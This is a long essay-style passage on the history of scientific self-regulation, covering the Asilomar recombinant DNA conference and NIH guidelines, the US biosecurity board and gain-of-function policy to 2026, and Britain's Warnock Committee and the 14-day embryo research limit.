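On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin explained that scientists might be legally liable if their work hurt anyone, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. Another speaker, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned the scientists to be careful or "there would be others who would step in", with less knowledge of the field and less sympathy for it. The organisers then spent the night writing a statement.

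They gave everyone a copy of the statement the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner asked for a response to a sentence saying that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over". An overwhelming majority raised their hands. People agreed much less on the details, and one man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's text. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

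The organisers went on editing the statement after the vote, which annoyed some participants. Cohen and Boyer later claimed the atmosphere had made people afraid to speak or vote as they wished. Fredrickson was not there, but he listened to the tapes and interviewed participants, and his account suggests that support for resuming work with precautions was real. However, few people could have studied the rest of the statement they were approving.

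The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment. Copying random pieces of DNA from mammals and birds, for example, required weakened bacteria and a laboratory with lower air pressure than its surroundings, because such DNA might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. DNA from frogs or fish required less strict containment. The organisers advised against some experiments for the time being, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with toxin genes. They expected to relax the rules as knowledge improved.

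### Rules with money behind them

NIH had already set up the advisory committee that Berg's letter requested. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the day after Asilomar and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It spent the next year writing permanent guidelines. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued them on 23 June 1976, and they were stricter than the Asilomar rules.

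The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two scales the committee used. Each permitted experiment needed a level on both. P1 to P4 measured physical containment. A P1 laboratory followed ordinary good practice, a P3 laboratory kept its air pressure low so that air flowed inwards, and a P4 laboratory had airlocks and required workers to shower on leaving. EK1 to EK3 measured how weak the bacteria were. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which was unlikely to colonise the human bowel. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

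The guidelines were not law. At first, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow them. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of this work, so a biologist who ignored the guidelines risked losing all research funding.

NIH enforced its guidelines in the case of Martin Cline. In 1980 Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. After an investigation confirmed that he had broken the guidelines, NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, recounts the case in his foreword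 to Fredrickson's memoir and calls the penalties "rather harsh".

The threat of losing grants does not explain all the compliance. Scientists had observed the moratorium without any such threat, and companies, which NIH could not punish, generally followed the guidelines too. Grace reports that companies often did so more rigorously than universities, because they could afford better facilities and had strong reasons to avoid an accident. The threat also did not stop everyone from breaking the rules. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, did so during the race to clone the insulin gene.

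### Cambridge and Congress

On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan for a new recombinant DNA laboratory. Professors testified before an overflowing audience, and high-school students sang "This Land Is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. After a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 (the count is from Science for the People's *Current Opinion*) for a three-month moratorium on work at levels P3 and P4. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and asked a board of citizens to study the question.

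The citizens recommended letting the research continue with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that required laboratories to train their staff and submit a safety manual to a new city committee. Even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for it. The ordinance was the first local law in the country to regulate genetic experiments. Cambridge Day credits it with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. Clear rules may have reassured companies, but the companies also had good reason to settle near Harvard and MIT.

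The Cambridge board's members were not experts, but they accepted the research with safeguards, as the Asilomar conference had. They had the NIH guidelines to build on, so they did not reach this view independently. But the outcome counts against the lawyers' warning at Asilomar that outsiders would be less reasonable.

In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, and some seemed ready to create a new agency. None of the bills passed. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA in those years. Berg thinks that Congress lost interest in a ban once it saw the commercial prospects. New evidence also made the hazards look smaller. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, for instance, scientists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ.

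The guidelines gave opponents of legislation a good argument, since NIH was already overseeing most of the work. Grace finds it plausible that the scientists' actions averted regulation. But their public warnings had also done much to create demand for it. If Berg and his colleagues had kept quiet, Congress might not have considered a law unless someone else had raised the alarm.

### From bacteria to patients

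NIH did not substantially relax the guidelines until the end of 1978. The original guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, also pressed NIH to appoint a wider range of people to the committee, which until then had consisted mainly of scientists. He and NIH eventually agreed on the revision (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*).

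The rules then loosened quickly. By about 1982 the committee had largely finished the task the Asilomar participants had in mind, and it left most of the remaining oversight to biosafety committees at universities and other institutions. Some Asilomar organisers had already proposed abolishing the committee and making the guidelines voluntary.

The NIH committee took up gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients, as a presidential commission on bioethics had suggested in 1982. By 1985 a working group chaired by Walters had written a list of points for researchers to consider. The committee reviewed each proposed trial in public, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, reviewed them in private. The first authorised trial began in 1990.

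The committee became less necessary as the FDA gained expertise. In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish it (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After scientific societies and others objected, NIH kept the committee but removed its role in approving trials. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of gene therapy and replaced it with one that advises more generally on new biotechnologies.

### What the scientists left out

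Grace's study is the most systematic attempt to work out whether Asilomar succeeded. She found that the accidents the scientists feared were close to impossible, so the precautions probably prevented no disaster. But they did make laboratories safer in general. Many chemists and physicists had moved into the field without learning to handle germs, and researchers commonly drew cultures into a glass tube by mouth. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers thought, so they would have given less protection than expected if the danger had been real.

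Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known at the time that the danger was small. Walters argues that nobody had a firm basis for estimating it in 1973 or 1975, so caution was sensible. This seems fair, since a precaution can be reasonable even if it proves unnecessary, particularly if it is temporary.

Other critics object to the questions the scientists chose. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, complained that the participants assessed the hazards of experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial ventures and deliberate misuse. The organisers had excluded weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda, though one working group called for a treaty against military uses.

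The Asilomar meeting did not discuss weapons. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Discussing weapons would hardly have stopped that programme. It might have made restraint harder, since fear of a Soviet lead had helped to defeat Oppenheimer's committee in 1949.

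Leaving out commerce is harder to excuse. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg found out a few weeks before the meeting and was horrified, but the participants never debated it. Cobb thinks that if people had known about the application by then, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

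The public was largely absent too. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group said that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation, more than any particular rule. He has objected elsewhere that this model rests on a mistaken view of democracy, because citizens should help decide what a technology is for. He and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and democracy, have called for new global institutions that would bring in a wider range of views.

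Baltimore and Berg reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They told Grace that a similar conference would not work for stem-cell research, where the disputes are not mainly scientific. Berg also thinks that the many journalists present kept Asilomar from looking secret, and that scientists earned public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own work.

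This explains well how 150 people agreed in less than four days, but it doesn't show that they were entitled to decide for everyone else. The best answer to the critics is that NIH later held the committee's meetings in public and added members from outside science. Even so, molecular biologists had already set the committee's agenda.

The historian Susan Wright goes further. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she calls Asilomar "an inherently political event" and says its organisers designed it to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. The dates partly support her account. Berg's committee had asked NIH to write guidelines seven months before the meeting, and the NIH committee was ready to start the day after it. If she is right, the participants ratified the choice of who would govern the research. They still had real influence over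 the rules, because nobody had yet decided which experiments could resume or how.

### A few years or a new direction?

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. Biologists later did most of the work they had postponed, and companies used the method to make insulin and other drugs. It is hard to name an important use of recombinant DNA that the committees prevented. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which suggests that the timing depended more on new evidence than on any one committee.

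The two committees had a more lasting effect on how the United States regulates the research. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that safety protocols agreed at Asilomar are still in force. The federal government still relies on conditions attached to research grants instead of a general licensing law, while Britain gave a regulator legal powers over such work. NIH might have written safety rules without Berg's letter, since some of its own virologists were already worried. But it would probably have started later, and scientists would have had fewer reasons to treat the first rules as their own.

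So Berg's committee and its successor steered the early years of the technology without changing its long-term direction. Restraint worked partly because, as with machine translation, a few public agencies held most of the money. The biologists also sacrificed little, since they gave up some experiments for a short time and expected to resume them. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted a permanent ban if the evidence had shown the experiments to be dangerous. Grace doubts that a ban would have been easy, given how much they wanted to continue their work and avoid outside control.

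### Borrowing the name

Capron organised a follow-up meeting in 2000, twenty-five years after his warning to the scientists. Blue and Hogan report that the participants, who included many of the original organisers, concluded that the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinions had become too polarised, and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to regulate themselves.

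The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, nevertheless chose the same conference centre for a meeting on AI in January 2017. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary commitments on research, ethics and long-term risks. Blue and Hogan find many of them vague. For example, one calls for "constructive and healthy" exchanges between researchers and policymakers without defining "healthy".

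The biologists had stopped work before writing rules, whereas the institute published its principles six years before it called for a pause. In March 2023 it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, but the leading companies carried on. The scientists who called for a halt in 1974 had included those most able to do the experiments, and most of their money came from government agencies that backed the effort. The institute had no comparable influence over companies that were competing with each other and relied on private investment.

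In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited social scientists, activists and Indigenous people, and put biological weapons and AI on the programme. With so many subjects, the participants did not try to agree on a single statement. They published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only about 30 people. The organisers also suggested discussing experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, but according to Cobb the participants said little about these experiments.

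## The US biosecurity board and research on dangerous viruses, 2004–2026

American scientists had already disagreed for more than a decade about the virus experiments that the anniversary meeting at Asilomar barely discussed. Virologists sometimes alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Many people call this gain-of-function research. An altered virus could escape from a laboratory, and someone could misuse the published results. Biosecurity specialists use the term "dual-use" for research that could serve good or harmful ends.

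Two kinds of board deal with these dangers in the United States. The 1976 NIH guidelines created institutional biosafety committees, each of which approves or refuses experiments at a single university, hospital or company. The institution appoints at least five members, and *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that at least two must come from outside it and represent the local community. A scientist at an institution with NIH funding generally cannot alter an organism's DNA without the committee's approval, but the committee has no authority over other institutions.

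The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity gives advice but cannot stop an experiment, withhold a grant or forbid a publication. The government set it up in 2004, three years after someone, almost certainly a federal laboratory worker, killed five people with anthrax. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the secretary of health appoints the chair and up to 25 voting members. An NIH employee calls or approves the meetings and sets the agendas, and the board gets a fifth of one person's time as staff support.

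### Two papers on bird flu

In autumn 2011 the board read two unpublished papers about altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent his to *Nature*. NIH had funded both studies, so the US government had some influence even over the Dutch one.

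The board's members thought the findings important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals. They also feared that the details would let others make such a virus, so they recommended publishing the conclusions without the details. On 20 December the government accepted this advice and asked both journals to omit the details. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. Neither journal had to comply, but both held the papers back.

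The board's advice depended on a secure system for sharing the missing details, and no such system existed. Health officials tracking bird flu might need those details, so the government promised to find a way to give them to people with a legitimate reason to know. Officials later concluded that they could not build such a system quickly, if at all, so they had to choose between publishing everything and keeping useful results from the countries where H5N1 was spreading.

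On 30 December the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the research could undermine its new agreement on preparing for flu pandemics. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year. In February the WHO held a technical meeting at which Fouchier and Kawaoka explained their studies and presented unpublished data. The participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier said he was "pleasantly surprised" by how much they agreed, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

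Both scientists revised their papers, and the health department called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. The members questioned the two men and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future and might help officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it, and doubted that health officials could make much use of the data soon.

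The health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board had delayed the two papers by a few months. Its members had new evidence that gave them good reason to change their minds, but the WHO meeting had already reached the same conclusion, so by March the board was following. If it had voted to withhold the details again, the government would have had to defy the WHO with no way to share the full papers privately with other countries. *Nature*, a British journal, might have published anyway.

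### A complaint about the agenda

One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, wrote to NIH that officials had designed the March meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". He accused them of caring more about getting out of a dilemma than about weighing risks and benefits. He also complained that NIH had left out an important group of senior flu experts and called the security briefing "useless". CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* describes the letter.

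Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, rejected this. In a reply that 660 CityNews (2012) quoted, she wrote that there was "no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee". According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she also said that her staff had sent members the draft agenda a week in advance and found no comment from Osterholm, and that he had not suggested any other experts to invite. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre, but its news service reported Patterson's side at length.

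Patterson's answers on procedure are fairly convincing, and nobody has shown that NIH rigged the meeting. The arrangement was still poor, because NIH had paid for both studies and its staff chose the speakers for the meeting where the board judged them. Patterson also insisted that the board's task was to assess the revised papers, and that nobody had asked it to reconsider its earlier advice. Officials could therefore narrow the question without putting pressure on any member.

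### From the funding pause to the 2024 policy

At a meeting in March 2012, the board's members urged the government to identify risks early in the research, because they thought a finished manuscript was the wrong thing to review. They also asked for guidance on gain-of-function experiments with flu viruses. On the first day of the meeting, the government issued a policy for overseeing the dual-use research it funded.

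That policy drew heavily on a framework the board had proposed in 2007, which defined research of concern as work that "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge" that others could misapply. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) quotes a later government definition that repeats this phrase and much of the wording around it. The board led here, but the government took five years to follow and acted only after the bird-flu papers had made the matter urgent.

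In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and announced a review of the risks and benefits. Accidents at federal laboratories had caused alarm that summer, and FDA staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. Six days after the announcement, the board held its first public meeting in almost two years. The White House had bypassed the board on the pause but now wanted its advice on what to do next.

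In May 2016 the board reported that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It was most concerned about experiments likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and it wanted officials to review these before funding them. White House guidance of January 2017 largely adopted this approach, and NIH lifted the pause that December. So the board shaped the content of the rules, though the White House had set the question and controlled the timing.

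After the Covid-19 pandemic began, the government again consulted the board, asking whether the rules were working. In March 2023 the board recommended combining the separate policies and covering more kinds of pathogen. The White House issued a combined policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later.

On 5 May 2025, a day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump stopped it by signing Executive Order 14292. He ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function. The board's last publicly listed meeting had been the previous November. This time the White House bypassed the board completely and set aside the result of several years of the board's work before anyone had tried it.

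### The replacement

The new policy came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The United States Government (2026) now refuses to fund research that is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be serious. Earlier policies required a review of such work but did not ban it outright. If a project might have one of these results but is not likely to, a new independent body of officials and experts must review it before an agency can pay for it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years.

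The new body would have powers the board never had. It would see proposals before the work began, as the board had recommended in 2012, and each year it could check up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work posed no such risk. Its verdict is formally a recommendation, but a project that needs review cannot get federal money without one. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the body, but by early December they did not seem to have announced that they had done so.

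The 2025 suspension continues until the new reviews are working and agencies have issued detailed guidance. It covers 40 projects, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The American Society for Microbiology objected more strongly, warning in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that stopping such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

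The twelve-page policy does not mention the board, which by then had almost ceased to function. In September 2026 NIH listed only five voting members, no meeting since November 2024, and no renewal of the two-year charter filed in April 2024. The administration cannot lawfully abolish the board because an act of Congress requires it, but officials can leave its seats empty and call no meetings.

The board's last assignment, under the 2024 policy, was to study how AI models and other computer tools might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Under the new policy, the White House science office will convene a group of government officials to monitor AI in biology.

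### How much the board changed

The best evidence for the board's influence is that officials kept using its ideas after it lost standing. The seven results in the 2026 policy closely follow a list in the board's 2007 framework, so even officials who ignored the board defined the problem much as it had. The board also asked for rules on gain-of-function research more than two years before the White House paused funding for it. Without the board's first vote on the bird-flu papers, the journals would probably have published them in full that winter, and the government would have had less reason to rush to issue a policy in March.

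But the board had adapted its list from a National Academies report, which also recommended creating a board of this kind. Without the board, officials who wanted a definition could have gone to the same report. They might have taken longer, and the details would have differed, but the subject would hardly have disappeared after the anthrax attacks.

The large decisions also came from outside the board. The White House started the pause in 2014, and Trump ordered the suspension in 2025. When the board did review a particular experiment, the scientists had already finished it. The board also had little influence over laboratories in the US or abroad that took no federal money. The 2026 policy has nearly the same limit. It requires institutions with federal grants to report risky work that others fund, but stopping all such research would take new legislation.

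The board steered the wording of the rules and, for a few months, the publication of two papers. It influenced which experiments took place only through policies that a president could replace. For years, much of the work it classified as risky went ahead after a review, and then a president banned funding for such work without consulting the board.

### Local committees and chance

A local committee can stop an experiment before it begins, which the national board never could, but institutions have used this power unevenly. In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 committees for the minutes of their meetings, which NIH requires them to supply. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many institutions refused and some had no active committee. Hammond recalled that the committee at Utah State University, a centre of research on biological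 weapons agents, had not met for about ten years, if ever.

Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 and found that many did not train their members and that many approved work without involving the whole committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions admitted they had no formal process for making sure the relevant experiments reached the committee. The committees that did not answer the surveys may have been worse.

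NIH does not audit the committees. Jessica Tucker, one of its officials, told Undark that this "isn't really our role as a funder", though the agency does act on problems it learns about. It once made the committee at Virginia Tech reassess all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, who later chaired that committee, said scientists there had been used to "rubber-stamping". He came to believe a committee could work well with a determined chair and the university's support. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright thinks the design is at fault, because each institution judges research it wants to carry out. Defenders reply that an institution has good reason to avoid accidents.

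Even conscientious reviewers may disagree. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer asked 18 experienced reviewers to judge the risk of misuse in four real projects from a student competition in synthetic biology. Each reviewer worked alone and chose how many projects to assess, so each project received between 8 and 11 expert ratings. For two of the projects, the ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The reviewers also considered eight possible responses, from extra training to stopping the project, and two experts chosen at random agreed on only about five of them. The experts' risk ratings varied as much as those of 49 students who took the same survey.

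Two of the eight experts who assessed one project wanted to stop it. Federal policy requires a committee of at least five to review dual-use research. If the eight were typical, there is about a 24 per cent chance, (1 − 2/8)⁵, that a committee of five would include nobody who wanted to stop the project. For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is about 51 per cent. Whether a proposal meets a serious objection could therefore depend on who is on the university's committee.

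This probably overstates how much real committees differ. Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, and their reviewers could not talk to each other or ask the project teams for more information. The sample was also small. Biosafety committees mostly judge the risk of accidents, on which reviewers may agree more than they do about misuse. Discussion does not always help, though, because if all five members of a committee start out in favour, talking it over tends to make them more certain.

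NIH is now changing the local committees more than at any time since 1976. In August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the old guidelines, and it took comments until 19 October. According to NIH's comparison of the two (NIH 2026), the committees would review work with natural pathogens that cause human disease as well as genetically altered ones. They could let a single member approve some kinds of low-risk work, which the present rules forbid. Institutions would have to post accident reports on a public website and, every four years, get NIH's approval of a written promise to comply.

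These changes would make it easier for outsiders to see whether a committee was active, but they wouldn't make committees' judgments consistent. The draft also leaves out institutions that receive no NIH support. In March 2026 ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's main association, had asked for a single risk assessment system that would apply regardless of who funded the work. Boston and Cambridge already come closer to this by requiring any organisation that works with recombinant DNA to have a biosafety committee, even if it takes no federal money.

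## The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit on embryo research

The American biosecurity board's ideas survived mainly in policies that any president could replace. Britain's Warnock Committee had more lasting success. In the 1980s it proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament put that limit, the committee's best-known recommendation, into a law that is still in force.

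The debate over embryo research arose from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place one or more of the resulting embryos in the womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. IVF often left spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study, partly to improve the treatment. No British law covered this research. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the public welcomed the birth at first but then grew more critical of IVF. Some people thought an embryo deserved full protection from fertilisation onwards, while others thought scientists should be free to study embryos for as long as they could keep them alive.

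In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, but only one embryologist, Anne McLaren. The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. Cavaliere notes that it never published this evidence or explained how it had used it, so nobody can tell how much the public influenced the result.

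### Why fourteen days

The committee reported in 1984 and declined to say when human life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts that the members thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. They asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. A majority concluded that research should continue because of its medical benefits, but under strict control because the embryo had a special status.

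The members considered stopping research at day 5, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, or at day 11, when implantation is complete. McLaren proposed day 14, which is about when a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo begins to form the three layers from which its organs will grow. This is also about the last moment at which one embryo can split into twins or two can merge into one, so before then nobody can say that an embryo will become one particular person. McLaren said that if she had to choose a stage and say "This is when I began being me", it would be this one.

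*Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, an article from the British fertility and genetics charity PET, calls the point about twins an odd basis for the rule, because no research embryo will ever become a person. The article also says that the primitive streak is not the beginning of the nervous system, as is commonly believed. The Warnock report put the first sign of the nervous system, the neural groove, at day 17.

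Warnock's report accepted that development is continuous, but said that the public needed a precise limit for reassurance. She preferred a number of days to a description of the embryo because anyone could count days, though she did not claim that day 14 was uniquely right. Critics on both sides called the number arbitrary, since an embryo's moral status hardly changes between day 13 and day 15. They were probably right, but speed limits also have to be numbers and are arbitrary in the same way.

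Three members opposed all research on embryos and refused to endorse this part of the report. Four others accepted research on spare embryos but objected to creating embryos for research, so the committee approved that practice by only nine votes to seven.

### Parliament votes for a ban

Many members of Parliament were hostile to the report. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, introduced a bill to ban embryo research, and on 15 February 1985 the House of Commons approved it in principle by 238 votes to 66. The bill had supporters in all the main parties, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) judged that the vote had probably destroyed the Warnock report's chance of becoming law. The two senior health ministers voted against the bill, but three other ministers in their department and three more members of the Cabinet voted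 for it.

The bill then ran out of time. Bills from individual members get only a few Fridays a year, and opponents used up the hours. On 7 June one of Powell's supporters, Andrew Bowden, moved that the House sit until it finished the bill. His motion came up at 2.15 p.m. Michael Foot, a former Labour leader, was still speaking against it at 2.30, when the debate had to stop. In October 1986 another supporter, Ken Hargreaves, complained in Hansard that opponents had prevented any debate on his version of the bill. With a little more time, the Commons might well have passed a ban in 1985.

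Scientists used the delay to campaign. In 1985, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which applied the 14-day limit before any law required it. Supporters of research also began to call an embryo of less than 14 days a "pre-embryo", a term that Cavaliere considers as much political as scientific.

Their most effective argument may have come from Powell himself. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, found that he hated embryo research but approved of preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test an embryo for inherited disease before placing it in the womb. This divided the opponents of research, and the campaigners exploited the division. In April 1990 a London team that included Robert Winston reported the first pregnancies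 after PGD.

The government also moved slowly. It consulted widely, and in 1987 it proposed to offer Parliament a choice between banning embryo research and allowing it under licence. According to *The embryo as moral work object*, the promise of a licensing authority was crucial to getting the law passed because it made scientists answerable to the public.

On 23 April 1990, days after the news from London, the Commons rejected a ban by a majority of 171, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. In 1985 it had voted for a ban by a majority of 172, but fewer than half of all members had taken part. Between the two votes, the ban's supporters lost only about 40 votes, while its opponents gained about 300. The campaign seems to have worked more by bringing in members who had stayed away in 1985 than by converting Powell's supporters, although the 1987 election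 had also changed the membership.

### A licence or a prison sentence

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990 and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the first regulator of its kind in the world. The Warnock report had recommended such an authority, and also that any unauthorised use of an embryo should "in itself constitute a criminal offence" (quoted in The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*).

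Anyone in Britain who creates or keeps a human embryo outside the body needs a licence from the HFEA, and can go to prison for up to two years for working without one. Nobody may keep an embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first, and the maximum sentence for breaking this limit is ten years. The HFEA has considerable power through licensing, but it cannot license anyone to exceed the limit, which only Parliament can change.

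Most of the people who use this power are not scientists. Nine of the fourteen members at the HFEA's November 2024 meeting were lay members, and a former chairwoman, Ruth Deech, recalled serving with "a bishop, a rabbi and an actress". Outside experts review each research application, and inspectors visit the laboratory.

The power to withdraw a licence can also be too severe. In *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for Parliament, HFEA officials complained that they could suspend or remove a fertility clinic's licence but could not fine it. Closing a clinic can harm its patients, so officials may hesitate to do it. Winston, now a member of the House of Lords, went further in the same debate and called the authority "no longer fit for purpose", though he was mostly complaining about fertility treatment.

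### The same number in the United States

An American board proposed a 14-day limit before Warnock's committee did. US rules from 1975 forbade federal grants for IVF research unless an Ethics Advisory Board had approved the project. In 1979 the board cautiously supported research on embryos, provided that nobody kept them alive for more than 14 days. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that 14 days seemed more than enough, because scientists still found it hard to keep an embryo alive at all.

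The government did not adopt the board's recommendations. It let the board lapse in 1980 and never appointed another, but the rule requiring the board's approval stayed in force until 1993, so no project could get a federal grant until then. A new panel supported the 14-day limit in 1994, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* notes, but from 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Privately funded scientists had no federal time limit.

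The British committee was influential because the government had asked for proposals it could turn into law, and scientists then spent six years defending them. The board in Washington had proposed the same 14-day limit five years earlier, but its proposal had no effect because no one in power took it up.

The limit spread widely after 1990. Twelve countries made it law, according to Highfield's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*. China put it into ethical guidelines in 2003, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional association, did the same in 2006. Germany, however, banned destructive research on embryos in the same year that Britain allowed it. The New Statesman reports that Germany and Ireland let doctors fertilise only as many eggs as they could place in the womb, which made the treatment less efficient but left no spare embryos to cause disputes.

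### A limit nobody could reach

For most of its history, the limit had no practical effect on research. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, calls it "a truly academic issue" for those years, because no one could keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor suggests that the limit may never have been a moral constraint, but perhaps "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

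The Warnock Committee's main effect was to keep embryo research legal. In 1985 the most likely alternative to a 14-day limit was a complete ban. By promising not to do something that was still impossible, British scientists kept the right to do everything they could already do, including the work that led to preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD).

It is harder to say what would have happened without the committee. Powell's bill was partly a reaction to the report, so without an inquiry the research might have continued quietly for some years under the profession's own guidelines. But Parliament was unlikely to ignore IVF for long, and a ban would have been easier to pass without a compromise to consider. The committee steered embryo research in Britain, but it needed the campaigners, some patient ministers and the parliamentary timetable to succeed.

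The limit began to matter in 2016, when one team in Britain and another at the Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Both teams ended their experiments by day 14. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* points out that the British scientists had to obey the law, while the Americans were respecting an international norm. This is the best evidence that the limit restrained scientists who were not subject to British law, but there were only two experiments, and a scientist who ignored the norm might have had trouble publishing the results.

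### Pressure to move the line

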